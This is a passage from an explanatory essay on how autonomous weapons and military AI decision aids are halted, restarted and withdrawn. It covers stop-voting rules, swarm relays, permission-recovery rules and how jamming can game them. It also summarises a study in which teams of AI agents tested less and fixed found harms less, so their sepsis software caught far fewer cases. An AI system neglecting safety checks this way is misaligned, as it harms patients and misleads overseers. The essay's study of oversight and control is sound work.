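The status passes down through several levels of command. In American practice, the commander of the whole force appoints an area air defence commander, who may have subordinate regional and sector commanders. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), the area commander may delegate authority over the status to the tactical level. With that authority, an air base commander could tighten the status of the base's own guns but not that of a nearby Patriot battery.

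Different levels of command can also hold the authority to fire at different targets. In an earlier edition of their air defence doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let the crews of short-range weapons decide whether to fire at drones and cruise missiles. Decisions about enemy aircraft normally stay with the sector commander or someone higher. This sensibly reserves the slowest procedure for the targets where a mistake is most likely to kill a friendly aircrew.

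An order that passes from area to region to sector to battalion to crew is handed over four times. If each handover takes two minutes, the crew hears about a new status eight minutes after the area commander sets it. If each handover has a 95% chance of succeeding, the order reaches a given crew only 81% of the time.

A crew that loses all contact takes full responsibility for its weapons and follows the last status it received. If that status was "free" when the radio failed at 11:50, a change to "hold" at noon won't reach the crew, and it may keep firing at anything it can't identify. Commanders could limit this risk by giving the looser levels an expiry time, as with expiring permissions for machines. For example, an order could be "free until 12:15, then tight".

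Conflicting orders are easier to settle when the status levels have an obvious ranking. Suppose every commander in the chain may make the status stricter for the units below, but nobody may loosen it beyond what a superior allows. A crew that receives "tight" from the region and "hold" from the sector then follows "hold", whichever arrived first. The drawback is that one nervous sector commander can leave an airfield poorly defended until a superior notices and intervenes.

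Weapons control status has two weaknesses for autonomous weapons. First, units may still fire in self-defence at every level, including hold. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was heading straight for them, so a hold order might not have saved the aircraft. Second, "tight" fails in the same way as a limit on target types if version 4.2 confirms the targets, so the confirmation has to come from another source, such as an operator who looks at the picture.

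### A set number must agree

American Minuteman nuclear missile crews follow a rule that requires several people to agree, though it governs launching more than stopping. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button* that the two members of a crew must turn a key and three switches at the same moment to send one "launch vote" to the missile. The missile needs votes from two separate crews. The National Park Service explains that the launch switches at the Delta One launch centre were 12 feet apart so that one person couldn't turn both keys, and that the second vote could come from another centre or from an airborne command post.

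The designers set a different number of crews for stopping a launch than for starting one. A single crew can try to block a launch. A crew commander told Stars and Stripes (2025) that if he and his partner tried to launch on their own, "there are other capsules that would stop us". But Wiese adds that several centres together can override one that blocks an authorised launch, so a lone crew cannot stop a launch ordered by the president.

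To stop the drones, one commander could propose a halt and send the evidence to the others. Those who agree would add their digital signatures, and each drone would stop once it had counted valid signatures from enough different commanders. Choosing how many signatures to require is the difficult part.

Suppose five commanders share the power to stop. When a mission has a real fault, each spots it with probability 0.7. When a mission is sound, each raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. They judge independently. If p is the chance that one commander calls for a halt, the chance that at least k of the five do so is:

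P(at least k) = sum, for i from k to 5, of C(5, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(5 − i)

Here C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i commanders out of five. If any one commander alone may order the stop, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^5.

| Commanders who must agree | Real faults that lead to a halt | Sound missions halted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.1% |
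| 4 | 52.8% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.00003% |

With one mission a day, a rule that lets any one commander stop a mission would halt a sound one every four or five days, and officers would soon look for ways around the rule. If three commanders must agree, a false stop would happen less than once in two years, but about one real fault in six would go unstopped.

Requiring two commanders to sign a stop is often better than requiring one or three. Suppose one mission in 100 has a real fault. Requiring two signatures then does the least harm on average if a missed stop is between about 16 and 700 times as bad as a false stop. Requiring three is better below that range, and above it any one commander should be able to halt everything. A missed stop that leads to an attack on a farmer's truck may well be hundreds of times as bad as a false stop that wastes a flight, but not as bad as a false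 stop that leaves a town open to missiles.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that each commander may stop only their own twenty of the hundred drones. When there is a real fault, the commanders stop 70 drones on average, but the chance that they stop all 100 is only 16.8%. False alarms stop an average of five sound drones per mission, compared with about 23 if any one commander may stop them all.

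The table also doesn't include the time it takes to collect signatures. If the second and third commanders need fifteen minutes to look at the evidence, the twelve drones will make about three wrong attacks in that time. A mixed rule avoids much of this harm by letting any one commander pause the drones for ten minutes and requiring two others to sign for a longer pause. The rule could allow each commander only one pause until the others have voted, so that one stubborn officer can't keep ordering them.

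### The coalition red card

Allies rarely give up the final say over their own forces. In the air campaign against ISIS, an American-led headquarters assigned targets to jets from different countries, but each country could refuse by playing its "red card". *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) describes the national teams that hold this power. A team must approve each target before its country's jets strike it. According to a summary from Utrecht University, the team asks whether it may strike the target, whether it wants to, and whether it can with the weapons available.

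Bruxelles2's *The military device against Daesh. A coalition headquarters in Qatar* (2014) reports that every participating nation had an officer responsible for its "caveats", the limits its government had set in advance. A government can also bring its aircraft home. That takes longer than refusing one target, but it prevents any later strikes by those aircraft without anyone having to judge each one.

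In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija, and at least 70 civilians died. The Netherlands had a red card but didn't use it. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, obtained documents from the Dutch government showing that the red card holder knew before the strike that the damage might exceed the official estimate. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the Dutch approved the strike after an American investigation advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night.

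A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that the strike had relied heavily on limited American intelligence, according to NL Times' *Dutch airstrike in Hawija took deliberate risks, resulting in civilian deaths*. The peace organisation PAX reports that the commission also found the Netherlands had too little access to its partners' intelligence. The Netherlands had a legally independent veto, but the information it used to decide whether to veto came largely from the coalition partner that led the campaign.

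Rank may have made this worse. Until 2018, the commander of the Dutch detachment held the red card, with help from an officer in Qatar. NL Times quotes a critic who thought the liaison officers there were probably junior to the commander, which matters when someone has to ask allies for sensitive information. The Dutch later split the jobs between a red card holder in Qatar and an officer in Jordan who ran the missions.

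The Dutch parliament also believed in a safeguard that didn't exist, as the defence minister had told members that the pilot could have aborted the attack. The commission found that the pilot had no say, because the weapons were released remotely.

A red card lets a nation stay out of a strike, but another ally can still attack the people at the target. Airwars reports that at least one other ally had refused the Hawija strike because of the available intelligence. Dutch jets then carried it out. Suppose a headquarters offers a bad strike to three allies in turn, and each would independently refuse it with probability 0.7. All three would refuse only 34% of the time, so the strike would go ahead in about two cases out of three. The coalition could make this less likely by sending each refusal, with its reasons, to the next ally before that ally decides.

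### When everyone sees the same faulty picture

At Hawija, several people had the power to stop the strike, but they had too few sources of information. The five commanders in the calculation would have the same problem if they all relied on a map on which version 4.2 had marked the launchers.

Suppose that in a fifth of the missions with a real fault, the map doesn't show it, so no commander spots it. In the other four-fifths, each commander spots the fault with probability 0.875, which keeps each one's overall detection rate at 0.7. Suppose also that in 4% of sound missions the map shows a fault that isn't there, and all five commanders believe it. Each commander's overall false alarm rate stays at 0.05.

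| | Independent views | One shared map |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults stopped if any one may stop | 99.8% | 80.0% |
| Real faults stopped if three must agree | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| False stops if any one may stop | 22.6% | 8.9% |
| False stops if three must agree | 0.1% | 4.0% |

Each commander judges as well as before, but combining their votes now helps little. No voting rule can stop more than 80% of the real faults, and requiring three commanders to agree causes about 35 times as many false stops. An enemy who can feed false data to the map controls all five votes.

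Adding voters won't help while they all rely on the same map. It would help more to replace one of the five voters with someone who sees something different, such as a patrol leader on the road where the trucks are burning, and to let that person halt the drones without waiting for the others.

### Passing a stop through a swarm

In a swarm, a large group of drones that coordinate with each other, a stop order doesn't have to reach every drone from headquarters, because the drones can pass it on. A drone that receives the order checks the signature, stops attacking, stores the order and repeats it to every neighbour for the rest of the flight. It stores the order because a drone that was behind a hill when the order first went out may come into range later.

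Suppose 100 drones fly in a ten-by-ten grid, and each can exchange messages only with the drones directly beside, ahead of and behind it. An order needs 18 relays to get from one corner to the opposite corner. If drones attempt a relay once a second and each attempt has an even chance of success, one relay takes two seconds on average, so a single route across the grid takes about 36 seconds. The order usually arrives sooner because it travels along many routes at once.

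Relaying also helps against jamming. In open air, a signal from a drone 300 metres away is about 1,100 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. The five drones in the jammed valley could not receive messages from headquarters, but they might still receive one relayed by another drone flying close to the edge of the valley.

Experiments have shown that large groups of robots can coordinate this way. In October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the Pentagon reported that the drones made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation without a leader. In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard had 1,024 coin-sized robots arrange themselves into shapes. Each robot could communicate only with others a few centimetres away, and estimated its distance from a few starting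 robots by counting how many times a message had been relayed. A stop order would spread through the same kind of relay. Forming a shape took about twelve hours, mostly because the robots moved slowly. Both experiments are evidence that relays work in large groups, but neither tested a stop order under jamming, so they are weaker evidence of how relays fail in battle.

The main danger is that the swarm splits. If links in a very large square grid of drones fail at random, most drones stay connected as long as clearly more than half of the links work. Below half, the grid breaks into separate pieces. A ridge or a jammer can split a swarm much more easily, because it cuts neighbouring links together.

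Suppose a ridge divides the 100 drones into groups of 60 and 40, and only the larger group hears the order to stop. If a majority of the 100 must agree to stop, the smaller group can never stop, because it has only 40 votes. The designers should instead require a majority to continue. The 40 drones would then stop when they lost contact with the rest. The 60 could continue if they had no order to stop, but here they have received one. If the swarm splits into three groups and none has a majority, they all stop, which is a false stop if the mission was sound.

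If the orders are signed and dated, a captured drone can't forge one or replay an old one. It can fail to pass an order on, but to keep the order from a drone in the middle of the grid, an enemy must silence all four of that drone's neighbours.

Letting the drones themselves halt the swarm is riskier. If any of 100 drones can stop the whole swarm, and each raises a false alarm on one flight in 1,000, the swarm will stop by mistake on about 9.5% of flights. Each drone would also need its own signing key, and an enemy who recovered one drone could use its key to stop the other 99. A drone that detects a fault should probably stop only itself and tell the operators why.

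### Traitors among the generals

Computer scientists have studied what a group can agree on when some of its members lie. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem as one of Byzantine generals surrounding a city. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, even though traitors may tell different generals different things. If the general who gives the order is loyal, the other loyal generals must obey the order.

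Three generals can't reliably agree on an order if one may be a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, Baker and Clark, who then compare what they heard. Baker received "attack", but Clark reports "retreat". Either Clark is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Baker can't tell which. Baker has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if Clark did receive "retreat", Clark has to retreat for the same reason. A treacherous commander can therefore always get two loyal lieutenants to follow different orders.

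In general, more than two-thirds of the members must be loyal if messages are unsigned. A group with m traitors needs at least 3m + 1 members, so 100 drones can tolerate 33 traitors but not 34. Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, so the loyal members can agree however many traitors there are. Clark can show Baker the order with the commander's signature, and if Baker holds a different signed order, both know that the commander is the traitor. The loyal members must still receive each other's messages. If those messages may not arrive, the two generals problem returns.

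Stopping needs much less agreement than a joint attack, because a drone that stops alone still spares whatever it would have attacked. If a traitor sends the stop order to only half the swarm, that half stops, and any of those drones that can reach the others will pass the order on.

Requiring commanders to agree still helps prevent false stops, since a single traitor with a valid key could otherwise halt everything. If up to t commanders may be traitors and the drones require t + 1 signatures, at least one signature must come from a loyal commander. The loyal commanders can order a halt on their own if there are at least t + 1 of them, so there must be at least 2t + 1 commanders in all. With five commanders, requiring three signatures protects against two traitors. Signed orders therefore need only a simple majority of the commanders to be loyal, whereas unsigned agreement would need more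 than two-thirds.

This reasoning fails when a partial halt is worse than none. If two missile-defence batteries cover each other's blind spots and only one stops, the enemy may get a clear route to both. Units that depend on each other in this way need to stop together or in a planned order, so their commanders still face the harder problem of reaching agreement.

### If everyone can stop it, will anyone?

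All these calculations assume that a commander is as likely to speak up in a group of five as alone, which psychologists have good reason to doubt. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Students in the larger group could each assume that somebody else would act, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility.

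If five commanders acted independently and behaved like the students in the larger group, at least one would call for a halt about 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as one commander alone. At least three would do so only 18% of the time, so the objection is much more damaging to a rule that several must agree than to a rule that any one may stop. If a lone officer's chance of calling a halt is 0.7, the figure used earlier, a rule requiring three of five does worse than that officer once each commander's chance falls below 61%, while a rule that any one may stop does worse only below about 21%.

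AI agents show a similar effect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams on two software tasks and ten consulting proposals. None of the tasks involved combat, and all the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. In one software task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a level that made this impossible, so they had to choose between safety and savings.

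A team of one manager and eight programmers usually made worse choices than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. The Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program less often than a single agent did, found harm less often and were less likely to fix what they found. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained much less in the second software task, a news recommender.

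In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap. That instruction closely resembles a rule that anyone may order a stop. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better, though how well varied by model. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

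The study suggests what to add to a shared power to stop, although officers are not language models and a soldier who ignores a danger may face a court martial. For every shift, the brigade could name one officer whose main job is to look for reasons to halt version 4.2. That officer would have a direct line to the patrols and the right to order a pause without asking. Everyone else should keep the power to stop too, because a named person can also fail, as the battle watch captain on the USS Gettysburg did.

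## What should a halted system do next, and who may restart it?

Suppose the officer responsible for finding faults halts the brigade's twelve drones, and the ten that still have a link stop attacking. Those ten are still in the air, with explosives on board and fuel for another hour. Someone must decide before launch what the drones will do instead of attacking and what must change before they may attack again.

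### Why "off" is seldom safe

A drone that loses power in flight falls, possibly onto a village. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives similar examples of robots, which can hurt someone by stopping suddenly while balancing, supporting a person or holding something dangerous. A ship that switches off its air defences becomes more vulnerable to missiles. A headquarters that closes its map program because it doubts the launchers marked there may also lose track of its own troops.

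The Department of Defense's (2021) safety guide for unmanned systems defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable risk for the system's current mode and surroundings. For example, an armed weapon is in a safe state when engaging a proper target but not during transport. The commander may therefore need a different safe state for each phase of a mission.

Some safe states are permanent, and a drone that has crashed in an empty field can't resume its mission. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes temporary halts, from which a system can recover, from aborts, after which it may not be able to. A commander who wants a pause needs a recoverable state, such as circling, from which a drone can resume its mission within a minute.

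**Returning to base** saves the drone and takes it away from its targets, but the drone needs enough fuel and a reliable position fix. The Pentagon's guide describes a ground vehicle that lost its command signal and drove to a preset exit point at reduced speed. It also warns that an aircraft with no return point in its software may keep flying until it is out of range. A returning drone can endanger the people who receive it, especially if a weapon has failed to release and might still go off.

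**Loitering**, or circling in place, suits a short halt because the drone can resume quickly, but it burns fuel and gives the enemy time to shoot. The guide mentions an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. Its preset safe state left it "spinning" until it ran out of fuel, and the guide suggests a remote shut-off switch instead. Unlike most military vehicles, a boat can switch off its engine almost anywhere, though it may then drift towards the enemy.

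Landing is the quickest way to end the flight, but it may leave explosives in a farmer's field and a working drone in enemy hands. In another of the guide's examples, an aircraft that lost propulsion tried to glide to a preset waypoint.

**Observe only.** The drone keeps its sensors running but can't attack. This is probably the best choice for the ten drones, which could photograph the burning trucks and help confirm the fault. The Phalanx gun does roughly this on standby, searching for targets without firing. But during a ceasefire, people on the ground can't tell a drone that is only watching from one that is about to attack.

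The system can **require an operator's approval for each shot**, as Patriot batteries do in semi-automatic mode. This takes time and attention. If each of the ten drones proposes a target every five minutes, an operator receives a request every thirty seconds. An operator who takes a minute to check each request can check only half of them, and may start approving the rest without looking.

A halted system can **hand over to manual control**. In 2009 this let controllers steer a runaway Reaper into a mountainside once they had regained contact. A handover requires a working link and a person who understands the situation, and ten drones may need ten such people. Under the Pentagon's guide, one operator should keep control throughout any transfer, so that two people can't each assume the other has it.

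### A gun on standby

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx gun, but its captain said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because it might otherwise shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. In 2003, commanders in Iraq put Patriot launchers on standby for much the same reason.

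According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the fighter's radar locked on to the ship at 9:02 p.m., the aircraft turned towards it at 9:05, and the pilot fired the first missile at 9:07. The crew put the Phalanx gun on standby at 9:08, but the missile hit at 9:09 and the ship never fired a weapon. The captain said he had no time to switch the gun to automatic, as the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reports. The formal investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) later released, found that the technician who should have operated it had left the control room on personal business.

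Automatic mode might not have saved the Stark. The missiles came in near the edge of the area the Phalanx gun could cover, and there is no sign that it detected them while searching on standby. But a crew that had begun to restart its defences when the fighter turned would have had about four minutes before the missile hit, instead of the one minute left when the gun went to standby.

Three days earlier, another American ship, the USS Coontz, had shown how to restart in stages. When an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The fighter never turned towards the ship. Each step shortened the time the Coontz would have needed to defend itself, and none harmed the pilot.

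### Permission that shrinks at once and returns slowly

At any moment, an autonomous weapon's software allows it to take some actions without asking an operator. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli calls this set of actions the weapon's permission state. His rule is that permissions should be withdrawn immediately but restored deliberately.

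Oktenli worries about what happens just after a weapon correctly stops. Suppose jamming cuts a drone's link and smoke hides its target, so the software withdraws permission to attack. Then one clean position fix arrives, or the link returns for a second. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that one good reading restores full permission. An enemy who can produce brief good readings could then influence when the weapon may fire.

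His proposal has four parts. Before the mission, planners list the conditions each kind of action requires. A drone might need only a rough position to fly home, but a precise position, a clear image and a confirmed target to attack. Losing one sensor then rules out only the actions that depend on it.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a friendly jet in 2024, shows what can happen without such a list. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship's identification system had failed repeatedly for weeks beforehand and that its data link with other ships and aircraft had suffered regular outages. The War Zone adds that a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before it fired. Neither account suggests that the captain's authority to fire narrowed as the ship's information got worse. A complete ban on firing would have been dangerous, since Houthi forces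 had tried to attack Navy assets more than 200 times in the preceding fourteen months. But a rule could have required the carrier's confirmation before the ship fired at anything on the jets' landing path.

Under the second part of the proposal, permission shrinks as soon as a required condition fails. It returns only after the evidence has stayed good for long enough, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval.

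The details of such a rule can determine whether it catches a gradual decline as well as a sudden one. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule for software agents that cut an agent's authority when a score of its condition fell by more than 0.1 in one step, and raised it only after three good readings in a row. When the agent's condition collapsed suddenly, the rule acted in the same step. When the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, the rule cut authority in only four of 100 runs. In these slower declines, agents on average had more authority than their condition justified for at least 15.9 of the 20 steps before recovery began.

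The rule failed because it detected sudden drops in the score but not low scores. Slowly thickening smoke could cause the same failure in a weapon's software. Designers can avoid this by setting a minimum, for example by forbidding attacks whenever the image is too poor to identify a vehicle, even if it worsened gradually.

In the third part, Oktenli ties permission to the evidence and software version it was based on. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a vehicle that version 4.2 is tracking. If the track jumps to another vehicle, or the drone switches to version 4.3, the approval lapses. Just before the drone releases its weapon, a small separate program could compare the target, the version and the time with the original approval. This would prevent what *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) calls acting under "stale authority". The paper proposes working out permission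 afresh from current conditions at the moment of action.

The Pentagon's 2021 guide describes a drone that receives an order to fire, then loses its link and follows its instruction to return to base. Under the guide, the drone and its weapons should default to the "planned or expected state" when contact resumes. That leaves it unclear whether the order to fire still stands. Under Oktenli's rule, the order would stand only if the evidence behind it were unchanged.

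Taken literally, though, the rule would prevent almost every attack. Oktenli says a permission should end when certain things change, including the sensor frame (a single image), and a video camera may produce thirty frames a second. Designers would have to decide how much change to allow. For example, a permission might remain valid while a targeted vehicle moves along a road at a plausible speed.

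In the fourth part, testers attack the recovery rule by trying to make a weapon regain permission too early or switch back and forth.

None of this would have protected the farmers, because version 4.2 mistakes a pipe truck for a launcher even in clear weather with every sensor working, when no evidence degrades and no permission lapses. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a monitoring program that surrounds the autonomous software and can force the system into a fail-safe condition. It concedes that defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. A monitor can readily check fuel, position and a camera's condition, but to catch the pipe-truck error it would have to recognise launchers better than the program it monitors.

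### One second in twenty

Suppose an enemy jams a drone for one second in every twenty. If the drone regains permission to attack as soon as each pulse ends, it may attack for 19 of every 20 seconds. If it must first go 30 seconds without jamming, it never regains permission, because no gap between pulses lasts longer than 19 seconds.

More generally, if the enemy jams for j seconds in each cycle of T seconds, and the rule requires c clean seconds:

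seconds with permission in each cycle = T − j − c, or zero if this is negative

| Clean seconds required | Seconds with permission in every 20 | Jamming needed to keep the drone halted, in one-second pulses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | constant |
| 5 | 14 | 17% of the time |
| 10 | 9 | 9% of the time |
| 30 | 0 | 3% of the time |

If the drone takes twelve seconds from choosing a target to hitting it and must have permission throughout, nine seconds aren't enough, so the ten-second rule also stops every attack.

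This is a problem for Oktenli's proposal. He points out that intermittent interference can take less effort than constant jamming and be harder to locate, and he treats this as a reason for slow recovery. Slow recovery does make it harder for an enemy to choose when a weapon regains permission, but it also makes the weapon much easier to disarm.

The enemy could therefore create a sanctuary by sending out occasional pulses around its launchers. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that giving a weapon full permission doesn't overcome the jamming but only allows the weapon to attack on poor evidence. That is true, but a launcher that survives in the sanctuary may still kill people in the next town.

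His stronger reply is that a system should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. Under this rule, even a jammed weapon may attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

The waiting time should depend on how long it takes to recheck whatever the jamming may have changed. If the pulses block only satellite navigation, and the drone's position error grows by at most 100 metres a minute, as in the earlier example, a one-second pulse adds less than two metres. A drone 500 metres inside its permitted area then has no reason to stop. If the pulses disrupt its targeting sensor instead, the drone may pick up a different vehicle afterwards, so it has to identify the target again. If that takes three seconds, it can have permission for 16 of every 20 seconds. A 30-second wait is far too long in both cases.

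The launcher is still safe from the weapon if the enemy can block the only evidence that distinguishes a launcher from a truck. The army then has to send a different weapon, get an observer close enough to look, or leave the launcher alone.

### Who may restart

On a firing range, anyone can stop the shooting, but only the officer in charge can let it resume. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes a similar rule for software agents, under which their autonomy can be reduced without authorisation but a human must approve each increase. The Pentagon's 2021 guide applies a similar idea to machines, which should verify that they are in a safe state before changing mode but may skip the check if the new mode is "safer".

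The main argument for making a system easier to stop than to restart is that a mistaken stop lasts only until someone lifts it, while nobody can reverse a mistaken attack. The person who calls a halt may also have to decide within seconds, based only on a rumour, whereas people usually have more time to investigate before a restart.

The person who ordered the stop knows what prompted it, but may not be able to judge whether the problem is over. A mechanic who heard about the burning trucks can't tell whether version 4.3 recognises them correctly. A higher commander can weigh the fault against the needs of the mission, but is also likely to face the most pressure to get the drones back. For a software fault, it makes sense to require approval from both a tester, who confirms the repair, and a commander, who decides whether the mission still needs the drones. Because they check different things,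 their agreement is more useful than that of two commanders with the same information.

The reason for the halt should determine who may end it:

| Why the drones stopped | What must be true before they restart | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An operator doubted one target | Someone has identified the target from another source | The operator |
| Jamming disrupted a sensor | The drone has rechecked its position and target | The software, within limits set before launch |
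| Version 4.2 mistakes pipe trucks for launchers | Version 4.3 passes the agreed image test | A tester and the brigade commander |
| A ceasefire began | The ceasefire has ended | The headquarters that ordered the halt |

Restarting should be quick when the alarm was false and slow only when the fault was real, because making every restart difficult would discourage people from halting the system at all. If a halt always grounds the brigade's drones for twelve hours, the brigade loses five days of flying to ten false alarms a month, and the mechanic will wait for proof before calling a halt. If an officer can check a false alarm and lift the halt in ten minutes, the brigade loses less than two hours to the same ten alarms.

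Automatic restarts need a limit too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a robot resume only after the problem is resolved and its authority renewed, and that its repeated attempts to recover by itself be capped. A drone that has lost and regained permission five times in ten minutes, for example, might return home for an engineer to inspect. But an enemy who learned of the cap could force the drone home by interrupting its permission five times.

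A rule that makes restarting harder than stopping works badly for missile defence under attack. Suppose a battery halts by mistake just as twelve missiles begin to arrive, one every ten seconds. If two officers need two minutes to approve a restart, all twelve get through unopposed. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a saturation attack (more missiles than it can easily handle) needs a different recovery rule from a weapon that searches for targets near civilians.

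The hold-fire order could expire, the reverse of a permission that expires. For example, the battery would hold fire for thirty seconds and then resume unless the crew renewed the order. The crew on the spot could also have authority to restart it without asking anyone.

A fast restart also has dangers. By Hawley's account, a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003 because one of its launchers returned to "ready" while the battery was in automatic mode. A battery should therefore restart in semi-automatic mode whenever there is time for a person to decide whether to fire.

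### What testers have to examine

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions, known as operational testing. It covers AI software as well as weapons, whereas the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook leaves out decision aids. The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI, such as language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The Pentagon plans to add both when test methods mature.

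Testers must evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. They also examine how well users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves the conditions in which it normally performs well. The manual calls for combining real equipment with simulation to explore failures and safely observe how a degraded system performs. Survivability and lethality tests must include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data.

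The manual also requires test organisations to help monitor systems already in use. Its examples are automatic alerts, ways to disengage a system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Going back to version 4.1 would help the brigade only if 4.1 didn't have the same fault. If the army retrains its models every night, yesterday's version probably has the fault too, so the army would need to keep an older one and check that it still works with the current equipment.

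Oktenli thinks existing policy already requires most of what his proposal needs, but doesn't explicitly require testers to record how a weapon's permission changes over time. He wants them to plot this permission during an electronic attack, to see whether it shrinks when it should and whether old approvals remain in force after a version change.

For the brigade's drones, testers could send one-second jamming pulses at intervals from five seconds to a minute and record when each drone loses and regains permission to attack. They should place both real launchers and pipe trucks in the test area and count the launchers the drones miss, because otherwise a drone that never attacked would pass.

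## How is a decision aid withdrawn once many headquarters depend on it?

Stopping the drones doesn't stop the allied headquarters from choosing targets with version 4.2. Suppose nine other headquarters have installed it too, and few of their staff remember how they found launchers without it. Closing the program still takes a minute in each office, but someone then has to do its work, and its results remain in the files of all ten headquarters.

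### What has to stop

A force that withdraws a decision aid has to deal with the model, its copies on other networks, the tools people have built on it, and the target lists and assessments it has already produced.

Replacing the model is usually the easiest part of withdrawing a decision aid. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one AI model for another on a classified network takes minutes. Removing every copy is harder, because armed forces keep their secret networks separate from ordinary ones, and deleting the model from one network leaves the copies on other networks in place.

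The slowest part of withdrawing a model is dealing with the workflows (series of automated tasks) that staff often build around it. One might collect the night's intelligence reports, use a language model to pull out every mention of a vehicle, and put the results on a map. If an administrator deletes the model, the map may keep showing yesterday's vehicles with no sign that the updates have stopped. If the model runs on three networks and supports twenty workflows on each, the force has three copies to delete and sixty workflows to rebuild or retire.

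How far a withdrawal has to go depends on the reason for it. If the model makes mistakes, as version 4.2 does, its past outputs are the most urgent problem, because people may act on them tonight. If the force has only fallen out with the supplier, those outputs may be good, and most of the work is replacing the model and the tools. If someone has tampered with the model, the force can't trust anything it produced, including any software it helped to write.

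### Methods, from minutes to months

The speeds here are rough, and they assume that the force knows where the copies are.

| Method | Who can do it | How fast | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one function | The software's administrator | Minutes | Every other function |
| Cut off users | The network's administrator | Minutes to a day | Automated workflows with accounts of their own |
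| Return to an earlier version | Whoever manages the software on each network | Hours, if someone kept an approved copy | Any fault older than the update |
| Let the licence lapse | The contracting officer | On the expiry date | Possibly the installed copies |
| Revoke the authorisation to operate | The official responsible for that network's security | A day to order, longer to carry out | Copies on other networks |
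| Replace the model | The company or office that builds the software, with security approval | Minutes to install, months to approve and rebuild | The old model's past outputs |

Switching off a single function is suitable when someone can describe the fault. For example, the allied headquarters could stop version 4.2 from marking launchers but keep it marking tanks, if its designers built a separate switch for each.

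Cutting off users doesn't stop automated workflows that run without anyone logging in, so the administrator has to disable the workflows' accounts as well. Returning to an earlier version can also work less well than expected, because staff may have written their prompts, the instructions they give a language model, to suit the newer one.

A software licence works a little like an expiring permission, since it lapses unless the contracting officer renews it. But the term may be a year, and headquarters may still be able to run the software after their right to use it ends.

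An authorisation to operate is a formal decision that the security risk of running a program on a network is acceptable. The official who gave it can withdraw it, but restoring it may take a new review. Withdrawal is therefore a poor way to respond to a doubt that might turn out to be mistaken.

Replacement is slow because it is the only one of these methods meant to keep all the work going. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). But a headquarters can switch off the launcher function immediately, recheck the strike list the same afternoon, and look for another recognition program over the following months.

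### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

In 2026 the US armed forces had to withdraw a language model, Anthropic's Claude, during a war. Its most important military use was inside the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that gathers battlefield data and helps identify targets. Palantir's technology chief told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

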